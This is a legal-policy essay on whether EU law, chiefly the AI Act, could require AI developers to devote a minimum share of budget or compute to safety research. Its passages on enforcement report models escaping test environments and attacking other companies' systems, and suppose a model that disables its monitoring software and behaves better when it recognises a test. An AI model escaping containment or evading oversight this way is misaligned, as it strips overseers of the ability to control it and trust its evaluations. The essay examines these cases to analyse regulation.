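# Could the EU require AI developers to spend a minimum share on safety research? Legal basis and proportionality

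## What a safety share is and how EU law makes binding rules

A safety share is a minimum fraction of an AI developer's research budget, staff time or computing power that must go to safety research, meaning work that makes models less likely to cause harm rather than more capable. The European Union already regulates the most capable models through the AI Act, which it adopted in 2024 and amended in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI. The Act requires their developers to assess and reduce certain risks, but sets no percentage for research. Whether the EU could set one depends on which EU institution has the power to do it, and on how far companies' fundamental rights protect their control over their budgets and machines.

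### One third of budgets, one fifth of compute

The best-known version of the idea dates from October 2023, when Bengio, Hinton and colleagues (2023), in *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress*, called on major technology companies and public funders to spend at least one third of their AI research and development budgets on safety and ethical use. Insurance Journal reported at the time that the group included three winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, and a Nobel laureate. They estimated that only 1 to 3 percent of AI publications dealt with safety, and they did not expect the open problems to disappear as models grew. Those problems included understanding a model's inner workings, testing for dangerous capabilities, reducing bias and defending against other people's misuse of AI.

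They presented the one-third figure as an appeal, but they wanted governments to require incident reporting, access for outside auditors and liability for foreseeable harm by law. No company or government appears to have adopted the figure.

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, had made its own promise three months earlier, but measured it in compute, meaning specialised chips and the time they run. In *Introducing Superalignment* (2023), it committed "20% of the compute we've secured to date" over four years to the problem of controlling AI systems much smarter than people, and set up a team to lead the work. OpenAI disbanded that team in May 2024, after both its leaders left. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, who said that it never got anything close to 20 percent and that managers routinely turned down its requests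 for extra chips. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got 1 to 2 percent, on the oldest hardware. OpenAI, however, told US senators in 2024 that the commitment had always covered safety work across the whole company and that it was still honouring it.

The wording of the pledge makes that dispute hard to settle. One of Kahn's sources said nobody had told the team whether it meant 20 percent in each of four years, 5 percent a year, or very little at first and most of it at the end. The phrase "secured to date" also ties the promise to the chips OpenAI had in July 2023. If a company held 100 units of compute then and doubled its stock every year, it would hold 800 three years later, and a contribution of 5 units a year would have shrunk to 0.6 percent of the total. A legislator who wanted a binding version would have to specify which stock of compute the share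 applies to, over what period, and whose work counts.

### Money, staff or computing power

The one-third proposal measures the safety share in money. Money covers both salaries and chips, and companies already keep accounts in it, though a developer that owns its chips has some freedom in deciding what cost to assign to an hour of their use.

Staff time made sense as a measure while people did nearly all the research, but that is changing fast. *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* (Soni, 2026) reports an estimate by Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, that Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026. The figure was below 1 percent in February, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (*Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作*, 2026). "Led" here means roughly that Claude does most of a task from a general instruction while people supervise.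 About 30,000 AI agents were working on Anthropic's main internal research platform at any one time. Such a company could assign a fifth of its researchers to safety while running nearly all its agents on capability work, and a headcount would not show the imbalance. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes the capital share of research spending, the part that pays for machines rather than people, as one measure of this shift.

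Compute captures the agents' work and is easier to check than most things a developer might report. Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, quotes the company calling it "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process". Anthropic put its own safety portion at about 6 percent of research compute in one week of July 2026. That figure probably understates the effort, because when work served safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. As 凤凰网 notes, Anthropic also warned that safety research usually needs less compute than training a frontier model. A minimum share set in compute could therefore push a developer towards large experiments when a few more good researchers would have achieved more.

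Percentages of compute also mean little without the denominator. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a developer that puts 50 percent of its compute into capability research, 5 percent into safety research and 45 percent into serving customers. Its safety share is 5 percent of all compute and 9 percent of research compute. The gap is far wider in an example from the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, a proposal for US regulation from a group that studies the future of AI. In that example, 70 percent of compute serves customers, 25 percent goes to safety and 5 percent to capability research. Safety therefore takes five sixths of all research compute, even though a floor of 25 percent sounds milder than one third. Press reports also disagreed about what one of Anthropic's percentages measured. Soni took a figure of 12 percent in the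 same release to be the safety share of research done by AI, while EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) took it to be AI-driven research as a share of all research compute.

No choice of unit settles what counts as safety research. A better method for reading a model's internal states may help its developer catch deception, but it may also help train a stronger model. In *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, Westover and Sheffield (2026) think the boundary is too fuzzy to classify work exactly, so they prefer to count doubtful work as capability work. The AI Futures Project tries to avoid the problem by proposing that developers be required to publish the results of their safety compute and, with some exceptions, the code. Auditors would then mostly check for publication, and a company that counted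 capability research toward its quota would be paying for work its competitors could also use. The drawback is that developers may keep their best production code out of safety experiments, which would make those experiments less relevant.

### One provider, four designs

To compare the options, suppose a company has 100 units of research compute and uses 8 for safety and 92 for capability. It is a provider under the AI Act, meaning that it develops a model, or has one developed, and places it on the EU market under its own name. If the law set a minimum of 20 units for safety, the company would have to move 12 units from capability to safety. Safety research would grow to two and a half times its size, and capability research would shrink by 13 percent.

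That arithmetic assumes the total stays at 100. The provider could instead take the compute from customers and leave capability research untouched, but it would then need 15 units, because each unit added to safety also increases the total (23 out of 115 is 20 percent). In Gan's model, new capabilities arrive on schedule if the compute comes from customers, but later if it comes from capability research. It would be easier to relabel 12 units of existing work as safety research and move no compute, which is why the definition of safety research matters so much.

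Only a fixed percentage floor is a safety share in the strict sense. Regulators can apply it without judging how dangerous a particular model is, but it may therefore require too much of one provider and too little of another. The percentage can also change over time. The AI Futures Project would start at about 5 percent of compute, low enough to do little harm if companies wasted all of it on capability work, and raise it to perhaps 25 percent once the rules seemed to be producing safety results.

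A duty to devote adequate resources sets no fixed amount. The provider must spend what its risks require, and a regulator who objects to the 8 units has to show why 8 is too few. The duty fits each case better than a floor does, since 8 units might be plenty for a modest model and 20 might be too few for a dangerous one. But every attempt to enforce the duty involves an argument about what is adequate.

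Under a duty to disclose its share, the provider publishes the figure of 8 percent and leaves it unchanged unless customers, investors or politicians press for more. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, describe how such reporting could work. The company logs each computing job's chip type, hours and who or what started it. It converts the hours on different chips into a common unit, sorts the jobs into capability work and everything else, and publishes the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of some 30 randomly chosen non-capability projects. An outside auditor checks the result. Dean and Larsen consider this basic version too weak against a company determined to cheat, but think further auditing measures could limit the error to about 6 percent. Anthropic has voluntarily taken a step toward such reporting. In *Measurements for understanding the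 pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, it says it plans to give independent evaluators access to its internal systems so that they can monitor such figures.

With a levy, the provider pays into a common fund that finances safety research elsewhere. The provider can still use all 100 units as it likes. If the levy equals the cost of 12 units, the burden looks similar, but the provider loses money rather than control over its research programme, and outsiders choose the projects. Gan mentions a related idea, a tax on AI chips to fund safety research, which the economist Charles Jones has raised as a question. The AI Futures Project would combine a floor with a levy by letting companies meet its proposed floor through donations of compute to safety nonprofits.

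Subsidies, by contrast, compel nobody. *AI Security Tax Incentive*, from the US policy group ARI, would offer a 25 percent tax credit for a company's spending on safety and security research above its previous year's level. The invented provider could decline the credit and stay at 8.

### Who in the EU can make a binding rule

The EU may act only within the powers that its member states have conferred on it in the Treaties, whereas a national parliament can usually legislate on any subject unless its constitution prevents it. Article 5 of the Treaty on European Union sets this limit on the EU and leaves all other powers with the member states. Every binding EU measure therefore needs a legal basis, meaning an article of the Treaties or of an existing EU law that gives the institution the power to adopt it. The EU courts can annul a measure that lacks one.

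EU measures also have an order of rank, and each must respect what stands above it.

| Level | Who makes it | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Treaties and Charter of Fundamental Rights | The member states; the Charter draws its Treaty rank from Article 6 of the Treaty on European Union | Confer powers on the EU and limit their use |
| Legislation | Usually the European Parliament and the Council, where national ministers sit, on a proposal from the European Commission | Binds companies directly (a regulation) or through national law (a directive) |
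| Delegated acts | The Commission, where a law grants the power | Supplement or amend non-essential parts of that law |
| Implementing acts | Usually the Commission, where a law grants the power | Set uniform conditions for applying a law without changing it |
| Codes of practice | For AI models, independent experts, with the AI Office overseeing the process | Offer providers a voluntary way to demonstrate compliance |

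Delegated and implementing acts have different functions, and neither outranks the other. Both are binding, but the legislature must make the major political choices, which limits how much of a safety share the Commission could introduce by itself. The Commission can also address a binding decision to a single company if a law empowers it to.

The Charter has the same legal value as the Treaties and binds the EU institutions. It protects the freedom to conduct a business, which includes a firm's free use of its own resources. The Charter gives the EU no new powers, so the EU could not base a safety share on it alone, even by arguing that people have a right to be safe from AI.

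The invented provider therefore has two separate defences. If the Commission ordered it to move the 12 units without a legal basis, the provider could win on that ground alone, without a court weighing its rights. If Parliament and the Council enacted the floor, the provider could still dispute whether the Treaty article they relied on allows it. It could also argue that the floor violates the Charter because it is disproportionate, which in EU law means unsuited to its aim, stricter than necessary or excessively burdensome.

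### The AI Act's two tiers

The AI Act is a regulation, so it binds companies directly. It has separate rules for general-purpose AI models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and which other firms build into their products. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* describes two tiers of duties, which have applied since 2 August 2025.

All providers of general-purpose AI models must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training content. Providers of models with systemic risk, the Act's category for the most capable ones, must also notify the Commission, assess and mitigate the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models against cyberattack. The AI Office, part of the Commission, supervises all these providers. A code of practice sets out how they can show compliance, and its safety and security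 chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk.

The Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk once its training has used more than 10^25 FLOPs, where a FLOP is a single arithmetic operation on a computer. That is a hundred times the 10^23 that the Commission's guidelines use to identify a general-purpose model. A cluster of 10,000 chips, each performing 400 trillion useful operations a second, would reach 10^25 FLOPs in about 29 days. A provider can argue that its model poses no such risk despite passing the threshold, and the Commission can designate a model that falls below it. The Commission is also reviewing the threshold.

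The systemic-risk tier is the natural place for a safety share, since it already covers the developers the proposals target. But its threshold counts the operations used to train one model, while a safety share concerns how a company divides its compute across all its research. A provider can report a training run of 10^26 FLOP without disclosing whether it devotes 8% or 30% of its research compute to safety. Article 55, which requires providers to assess and mitigate systemic risks, comes closest to addressing that division.

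## Whether the AI Act's systemic-risk duties already require safety research

Article 55(1) gives providers of general-purpose AI models with systemic risk four duties. It does not mention research or set an amount of money, staff time or compute. The Digital Omnibus did not change these duties. Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a law firm's marked-up version of the Act, shows no edits to them.

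| Duty | What the provider must do | How the Act sets the level |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Article 55(1)(a) | Evaluate the model, and attack it deliberately to find its weaknesses | Standardised methods that reflect the state of the art |
| Article 55(1)(b) | Assess and mitigate possible systemic risks, including their sources, from the model's development, marketing or use | No stated level |
| Article 55(1)(c) | Track, document and report serious incidents and possible corrections | Without undue delay |
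| Article 55(1)(d) | Protect the model and its physical infrastructure against cyberattack | An adequate level |

A provider can breach the AI Act's systemic-risk duties through outdated tests or weak security, but the Act sets no level of spending that would satisfy them.

The duties to evaluate and mitigate depend on what counts as a systemic risk. Under Article 3(65), the risk must be specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. It must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because the model reaches many users or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. The harm must also be able to spread at scale through products other firms build on the model. The European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency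 requirements* gives examples such as chemical and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over an AI system. In its answers to companies' questions, the Commission adds that providers must consider how far a model can act on its own.

This definition covers less than most people mean by safety research. The one-third proposal of 2023 would have counted work on bias in a modest model, which need not concern a systemic risk. Article 55 requires a provider to deal with the foreseeable risks of its own models. It does not clearly cover AI systems that nobody has built yet, such as the much smarter ones that OpenAI's 20 percent pledge concerned.

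### When mitigation has to start with research

The best argument for a research duty starts from the word "mitigate" in Article 55(1)(b). A provider that only describes a risk has not mitigated it, and the duty extends to the risk's sources. Suppose a provider finds that its new model recognises tests and behaves better during them than in ordinary use. Its evaluations then no longer measure the risk, and filtering the model's answers would leave the cause in place. If no published method removes the behaviour, someone has to find one, and the provider is the obvious candidate because it has the model, the training data and the chips.

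The duty to evaluate supports the same conclusion. The state of the art changes, so a provider cannot rely on the tests it used two years ago. The systemic-risk tier by definition includes models that are among the most advanced, for which ready-made tests are most likely to be missing. A company that builds the first model with a dangerous ability may have to design the test for that ability.

Developers have supplied evidence that adequate safeguards are missing. *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough* (Soares, 2026) describes an essay in which Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for a pause so that safety research could catch up. The heads of OpenAI and Google DeepMind backed the idea. Their support for a pause makes it harder for these companies to maintain that existing methods are enough to mitigate the risks.

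The Act's purpose also supports the view that these duties require safety research. Article 1 aims for a high level of protection for health, safety and fundamental rights, and Article 55(1)(b) covers possible risks, so a provider has to act before any harm occurs. Risto Uuk of the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on AI risk, told The Next Web in July 2026 that companies should prevent harm and not merely correct it afterwards. If prevention requires knowledge that nobody has yet, a duty to prevent harm seems meaningless unless providers must also look for that knowledge.

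### Stopping instead of researching

However, research is only one way to mitigate a risk. The provider in the example could instead reduce the risk by keeping the model off the market, selling it without the ability to act on its own, or ending the training run. Article 55 therefore makes research compulsory, at most, for a provider that wants to go ahead with a model whose risks it cannot yet control. Amodei's essay fits this reading, since he wanted companies to slow down while the research caught up.

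Under other rules, developers are normally expected to stop when a safeguard is missing. Article 60(7) covers real-world tests of high-risk AI systems, such as software for sorting job applicants. After a serious incident, the developer must mitigate the problem immediately, suspend the test until it can, or end the test. This provision does not apply to general-purpose models, but it shows how the legislature dealt with the same difficulty elsewhere in the Act. Companies that sign the code of practice for general-purpose models similarly undertake to continue developing, selling or using a model only if its systemic risks are acceptable (Pistillo, 2025, *Internal deployment in the AI Act*).

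However, withdrawing a model from sale does not remove the risk if the provider has already published its weights (the numbers that determine its behaviour), because anyone can keep a copy. The case for a research duty is strongest here, since research into defences may be the only mitigation left.

The duty to evaluate is also limited, because it refers to "standardised" protocols and tools, which are existing methods that others share. A provider must keep up with these methods and adapt them to its model, which takes skilled people and a good deal of compute, but the text does not require it to advance the field.

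### A specific project or a fixed percentage

Article 55 can therefore support a duty to do the research that a specific risk requires if the provider insists on continuing, which is very different from a duty to devote a minimum share to safety. Take again the provider that devotes 8 of its 100 units of research compute to safety. Suppose 3 units of work would reveal why its model behaves differently during tests, but all 8 go to other problems. If the provider releases the model anyway, it is in breach of Article 55, and it could have avoided the breach by moving 3 units within its existing safety budget. If it raised safety research to 20 units and still ignored the problem, it would satisfy a 20 percent floor and remain in breach. Another provider, with a less dangerous model, might deal with all its systemic risks with 2 units.

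The rest of the Act makes it hard to read a minimum percentage into Article 55. The legislature stated a number where it wanted one, such as the threshold of 10^25 operations in Article 51. It was also explicit about resources. Article 57(4) requires member states to ensure that their authorities have sufficient resources for regulatory sandboxes, the supervised environments in which companies try out new AI systems, and Article 64(3) entitles the AI Office to adequate resources for enforcement. The chapter on general-purpose models contains no resource requirement for providers. The legislature did not add one when it amended the Act in 2026, but that is weak evidence of its intent, because the amending law, the Omnibus, was a simplification law.

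Article 56(2)(d) also weighs against a percentage. Under it, the risk measures in codes of practice should be proportionate to the risks, taking into account their severity and probability, whereas a fixed share would not vary with either. The Act's aims under Article 1 include the internal market and innovation as well as a high level of protection. A duty tied to specific risks serves all three, since a provider need not pay for research that its risks do not call for.

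The AI Office's first formal questions to providers also concern specific safeguards. Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said they were about security, external evaluation and monitoring of how people use the models. She did not list research budgets. *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the security questions include whether models run in environments that they cannot break out of. According to Bot Mutiny's *EU AI Office Questions OpenAI, Anthropic* (2026), the Act's Scientific Panel, a group of independent experts, warned that leading companies were investing in ever more powerful models with inadequate security and safety practices. The panel's complaint was about those practices, however, and the reports mention no minimum level of spending.

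### The research that the Act leaves alone

Even the narrow duty must be consistent with three provisions that exclude research from the Act. These provisions matter even more for a minimum share of spending on safety research, because much of the work it would measure takes place before a model reaches the market.

Article 2(6) excludes from the Act AI systems and models developed and put into service solely for scientific research and development. A general-purpose model that also writes code for customers is not excluded. Under recital 25, one of the explanatory paragraphs at the start of the Act, a system that merely helps with research is still covered.

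The Act does not define scientific research, so Pistillo borrows a distinction from REACH, the EU's chemicals regulation, which separates scientific from product-oriented research by scale and purpose. Experiments under controlled conditions with less than a tonne of a substance a year are scientific, while a project to scale up production is product-oriented. By analogy, Pistillo classes mechanistic interpretability, the study of how a model computes its answers, as scientific. So is research on "model organisms", which are models that researchers deliberately train to have a flaw, such as a hidden objective, so that they can examine it. Work on using chips more efficiently would count as product-oriented.

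Pistillo offers this only as a starting point. The EU's data protection law sets no size limit for scientific research, physicists run experiments as large as the Large Hadron Collider, and a discovery about how models work may later improve a product. If he is right about the clear cases, the Act exempts some of the experiments that a safety share would promote. The duty to research a specific risk would remain, because Article 2(6) exempts the experimental model but the provider must still mitigate the risks of the model it sells.

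Article 2(8) excludes research, testing and development on a model before the provider places it on the market or puts it into service, except for testing in real-world conditions. Article 3(63) may also keep unreleased models outside the systemic-risk duties, because its definition of a general-purpose AI model leaves out models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. If an unreleased research model is not a general-purpose AI model under that definition, it cannot be one with systemic risk, and Article 55 does not apply to it.

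It is less clear what happens when a company uses an unreleased model in its everyday work. This stage can last a while. OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for six months before releasing it, and Pistillo cites an estimate by the evaluator METR that internal models were about two months ahead of public ones in early 2026. He sees two ways in which the Act could cover them:

- Companies rarely use a bare model. They build it into a system with tools and permissions, and under recital 97 a provider that puts such a system into service also places the model on the market.
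- The Commission's guidelines on general-purpose models list use in internal processes among their examples of placing a model on the market.

*You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) likewise warns companies not to assume that keeping a model in-house puts it outside the Act's scope.

Both routes have gaps. Recital 97 exempts purely internal processes if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. An agent that writes much of the code for the next commercial model would probably be essential, but one that sorts the company's job applications might be covered only because it affects the applicants' rights. A company's own use of a system counts as putting it into service only if that use is in the EU, so a model that staff run solely in California may fall outside the Act, at least until someone in the EU uses its output.

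More fundamentally, a recital can help interpret an article but cannot override it. Pistillo relies on this rule himself when he rejects a wide research exemption based on recital 109. A provider could invoke the same rule against recital 97, because Article 2(1) covers general-purpose models only when someone places them on the EU market. The Commission's guidelines are weaker still, since they do not bind the courts.

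### The dispute over escaped agents

These provisions became the subject of a public dispute in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI disclosed that unreleased models had left their closed test environment without human direction and attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models (MLex, 2026). Days later, Anthropic reported that some of its Claude models had hacked into three companies during cybersecurity tests (Foo, *EU in talks with OpenAI, Anthropic after rogue AI agent hacks*, Reuters). Google disclosed a similar incident with a Gemini model in September. Andrš notes that OpenAI's technical report attributed the broadest confirmed role in the Hugging Face attack to a research model used only internally. Article 3(63) might leave such models outside the Act.

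The Commission interprets its powers broadly. It told Soares in September that the systemic-risk duties apply from the start of a model's large pre-training run until its retirement. It also thinks OpenAI should have reported a May incident in which its models escaped a test environment and interacted with RubyGems, a service that distributes software packages. In October, however, an unnamed Commission official told Euronews that the Commission would not enforce the Act in the testing phase, but that the Act becomes enforceable once an escaped model affects the EU market (*EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents*, 2026).

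Barry Scannell, a partner at the law firm William Fry, disagrees. He told Euronews that the Act clearly does not cover development and testing, and that it was "a bit of a stretch" to treat an escape as putting an agent into service. Gianmarco Gori, a legal researcher at the Vrije Universiteit Brussel, sees no consensus. He describes the Act as product legislation, built around when a company places something on the market. Brando Benifei, who led the European Parliament's negotiations on the Act, believes the Commission has the legal powers it needs, but the power he described, to restrict or recall models, concerns those already on the EU market. Sergey Lagodinsky, a Green member of the Parliament, asked the Commission to explain how it interprets the exemption.

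The Commission's view is strongest for models being developed for release. Article 55(1)(b) expressly covers risks from development, and Article 52(1) requires a provider to notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model will meet the high-impact condition. The provider may learn this before training ends. The code of practice also applies the duties throughout a model's life, including before release. Pistillo rightly separates this case from the question of whether the Act covers models that never leave the company. A provider that sells a model can hardly claim that how it trained the model is irrelevant to Article 55.

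Scannell seems to have the better argument about a model that the company never releases, at least if the company uses it only for research. Putting a system into service means supplying it for its intended purpose, and a company that loses control of an agent has not supplied it to anyone. The rule on real-world testing does not fit well either. Article 3(57) defines such testing as a temporary trial of a system for its intended purpose, to gather data and check that the system complies with the Act, and an accidental break-in at another company is not such a trial. The Commission can still rely on recital 97 if the company had already built the model into a system for everyday use in the EU. No EU court has decided the point, and in early December the Commission was still assessing OpenAI's and Anthropic's replies, according to *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes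 loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

Whether Scannell or the Commission is right, Article 55 does not govern how a whole company divides its compute, so their disagreement matters less for a safety share than one might expect. If Scannell is right, the article does not cover much of the 92 units that the invented provider spends on capability research, because that work concerns models that are not yet on the market. If the Commission is right, the article does apply to that work, but only in relation to the risks of particular models.

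### Why a fine needs a written rule

Even a court that accepted the research argument could not uphold a fine for missing a spending percentage that the Act does not state. The principle of legal certainty requires EU law to be clear enough that people can know their obligations in advance, and the courts apply it strictly to rules with financial consequences. In *Könecke* (1984), a case about aid for storing beef, the Court of Justice held that even a non-criminal penalty needs a clear and unambiguous legal basis.

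A duty can still support a fine without containing a number. In *Evonik Degussa* (2008), a cartel case, the Court accepted that the law on fines may be broad and leave the Commission discretion, as long as a careful business can foresee the consequences of its conduct, with legal advice if necessary. Suppose a provider's own evaluations revealed a serious risk of losing control of a model, and the provider released it anyway, with no working safeguard and nobody assigned to look for one. The Commission could probably fine the provider, because it could have worked out from Article 55(1)(b) that this was unlawful.

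No lawyer could have told the same provider that Article 55 required it to devote 20 percent to safety research. The minimums in public debate run from about 5 percent to one third, and Article 55 gives no reason to prefer one to another. It also doesn't specify the unit, the period or the total used to calculate the share, and these choices can determine whether a developer complies. If Article 55 implied a minimum of 8 percent, the developer in Gan's model would be breaking the law if the total were all its compute (5 percent) but complying if it were research compute alone (9 percent).

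The Commission could reduce the uncertainty about specific duties by saying in advance what it expects. Harshvardhan Pandit, a researcher at Trinity College Dublin, told Soares that regulators should clarify which mitigation measures they could require, such as limiting a model's internet access until the provider has solved a safety problem. Such guidance would make an existing Article 55 duty easier to enforce. It could not set a minimum share of spending for safety research, because guidelines cannot impose new obligations.

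A low safety share may still be useful evidence. If a provider left a known risk unexamined while spending 92 of its 100 units on capability research, the Commission could argue that the provider had the means to investigate and chose not to. However, the breach would be the failure to mitigate the risk, so a provider that had dealt with all its systemic risks for 2 units would not be in breach.

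## Orders and binding commitments aimed at a single provider

The AI Act lets the Commission question a provider, test its model and request specific changes. These powers come closer than anything else in the Act to letting the EU direct a company's research, because the Commission can tailor its request to a fault it has found in a particular model. A fine for breaching Article 55, by contrast, punishes a provider for a past failure but does not itself require anyone to work on the problem.

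### From an expert alert to a fine

| Step | Trigger | What the Commission can do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Expert alert (Article 90) | The Scientific Panel has reason to suspect that a model poses a concrete, identifiable risk at EU level, or that it belongs in the systemic-risk tier | Use the powers below to assess the matter |
| Information request (Article 91) | The Commission needs the information to assess compliance, or the panel makes a substantiated request | Demand documents and answers by a deadline |
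| Evaluation (Article 92) | The information is insufficient to assess compliance, or the Commission wants to investigate systemic risks | Test the model, with outside experts if it wishes |
| Request for mitigation (Article 93(1)(b)) | An evaluation has raised a serious and substantiated concern about a systemic risk | Request mitigation measures |
| Restriction, withdrawal or recall (Article 93(1)(c)) | The step is necessary and appropriate | Limit or end the model's availability in the EU |
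| Binding commitment (Article 93(3)) | The provider of a model with systemic risk offers mitigation measures during a structured dialogue | Make the offer binding and close the matter |
| Fine (Article 101) | The provider breaks the Act, intentionally or negligently, or fails to comply with any of the requests above | Fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

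All of these powers took effect on 2 August 2026, a year after the duties they enforce. Osborne Clarke's marked-up text also shows that providers have until 2 August 2027 to bring models released before August 2025 into compliance. The detailed rules for evaluations and proceedings took effect on 10 August 2026, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*.

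The Commission does not have to take these steps in order. It can request information without an expert alert, and it can fine a provider for breaching Article 55 without first requesting any measure. But it must evaluate the model before it can request mitigation.

That condition matters because of a gap in Article 93. Article 93(1)(a) lets the Commission tell a provider to comply with Articles 53 and 54, which cover matters such as documentation, copyright and the appointment of an EU representative, but it does not mention Article 55. If a provider has neglected a systemic risk, the Commission can fine it or restrict the model, but it can make the provider mitigate the risk only if an evaluation has raised a serious concern. The Commission does not need to prove a breach, so a provider that has followed every rule may still receive a request if its model's evaluation raises such a concern.

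*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) allows the European Commission to demand, for an evaluation, the model's weights, its source code and every level of access that the provider's own employees have. The Commission may also require the provider to switch off logging that would reveal what the evaluators are doing. Before August, the Commission had to negotiate access. The Next Web reported that it sought access to Anthropic's Mythos model for months before the company agreed in June. A Commission spokesperson told reporters that it would secure access, if needed, once its powers began, according to IAPP, the privacy professionals' association. Elisabetta Righini, a partner at the law firm Sidley Austin, points out that a provider can now be fined separately for blocking an evaluation, even if the model turns out to be harmless.

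A structured dialogue is a formal conversation between the AI Office and the provider. The AI Office may hold one before it requests information, access or measures, but only a dialogue about measures can produce a binding commitment. The AI Office does not have to hold a dialogue, so a provider cannot insist on settling.

The Commission also gave itself an emergency power in the 2026 regulation. If there is an urgent risk of serious damage and the Act appears to have been breached, the Commission can order interim measures, such as keeping a model off the market, before it opens proceedings. The Act's articles on model providers do not mention interim measures, so a provider might argue that the Commission could not create them in an implementing act. An emergency order is also poorly suited to research that may take months.

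### An order to fix one fault

Suppose the Scientific Panel alerts the AI Office that a widely used model may be evading oversight. Its provider is the invented company with 100 units of research compute, of which 8 go to safety. The AI Office asks for the company's test records and for a list of the people and chips assigned to the problem. The list is empty and the records are sparse, but they include an internal plan that managers had turned down, with an estimate that 3 units of compute for six months would be enough to find the cause.

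The Commission's experts then evaluate the model on 1,000 long tasks, and in 40 of them it disables the software that monitors it. It never does so when the task looks like a test, so the company's own tests missed the behaviour. This behaviour would probably amount to a serious and substantiated concern about loss of control. The Commission could ask the provider to require human approval for the model's riskier actions and to show an independent tester that the monitoring works. Both are ordinary mitigation measures. Could it also ask the provider to devote 3 units to finding the cause until the fault is fixed?

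The Act does not define "mitigation measures", and Article 93 does not list them. The main argument against counting research as one is that using compute does not by itself reduce risk. A provider could use 3 units of compute on badly designed experiments, comply fully with the request and leave the model as dangerous as before. Requesting a result instead avoids this problem and leaves the provider free to choose its methods.

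However, a request for a result works only if someone knows how to achieve it. When no method exists, the Commission can reasonably demand only a serious attempt, with restrictions on the model in the meantime. Article 55(1)(b) also covers a risk's sources, which in this case are unknown. A request to put named staff or a stated amount of compute on a specific fault therefore seems defensible, at least where the provider has neglected the problem. No EU court has ruled on the point.

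The request would have to match the evaluation closely. Article 93 allows only what is "necessary and appropriate", and it ties mitigation to the concern the evaluation raised. The 3 units meet that standard fairly well, because the figure comes from the provider's own plan and the work concerns the fault the experts found. If the Commission told the provider to raise its safety share from 8 to 20 units, it would have to justify 12 more units when the evidence supports only 3. The other 9 might fund good research on biological weapons or bias, but the evaluation found no problem in those areas.

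Even the request for 3 units would need an end date. The reason for it would disappear once the provider had found the cause and an independent test had confirmed the repair, and usually also if the provider took the model off the EU market. If the provider could show that 1 unit was enough, or that it had already moved 3 units from other safety work, the Commission would have no basis for asking for more.

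Although Article 93 uses the word "request", a provider that ignores one risks a fine under Article 101. The maximum fine is €15 million or, for companies with a turnover above €500 million, 3 percent of turnover. A company with a turnover of €20 billion could therefore be fined up to €600 million. Because the request has legal consequences, the provider could ask the EU's General Court to annul it.

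### Why a provider may promise more than the Commission could order

These limits are less strict if the provider itself offers to spend the money. During the dialogue, the invented company might offer to spend 10 units on oversight research over two years, with an outside auditor checking the spending. The Commission probably could not order that much, but it could make the offer binding.

The Court of Justice explained the difference in *Commission v Alrosa Company Ltd* (2010). De Beers, the largest supplier of rough diamonds, had agreed to buy $800 million worth a year from Alrosa, the second largest. The Commission suspected that this breached competition law. The companies jointly offered to reduce the sales to $275 million by 2010, but the Commission did not accept. De Beers then offered on its own to stop buying from Alrosa from 2009, and the Commission made that commitment binding.

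Alrosa, which had lost its biggest customer without agreeing to it, challenged the decision in court. The General Court annulled the decision because it found a complete ban disproportionate when milder solutions existed, but the Court of Justice reversed that judgment. When the Commission imposes a remedy, it has to show that the remedy is proportionate to the breach and necessary to end it. When it accepts a commitment, it has to check that the offer meets its concerns and that the company has not also offered a milder one that would meet them adequately, and it has to consider the interests of third parties. It does not have to look for milder solutions itself, and the Court held that judges should intervene only if the Commission's assessment is manifestly wrong.

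The Court reasoned that the company knowingly accepts that its concessions may exceed what the Commission could impose, in exchange for avoiding a finding that it broke the law and possibly a fine.

The De Beers commitment also shows that such a promise can include specific amounts. According to *Kroes breekt diamantmonopolie De Beers open*, which carries the Commission's announcement, De Beers had to reduce its purchases from $600 million in 2006 to $500 million in 2007 and $400 million in 2008, supervised by a monitoring trustee. An AI provider could likewise promise to spend set amounts of compute on research into one risk, on a fixed schedule, with an auditor checking the logs.

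Most of *Alrosa* should carry over to the AI Act because Article 93(3) closely follows the competition rule. The company makes an offer, and the Commission makes it binding by decision and declares that it has no further grounds for action. If the invented provider offered only 10 units, the Commission would not have to consider whether 3 would be enough. If the provider offered 3 as an alternative, and 3 were adequate, the Commission should accept the smaller offer.

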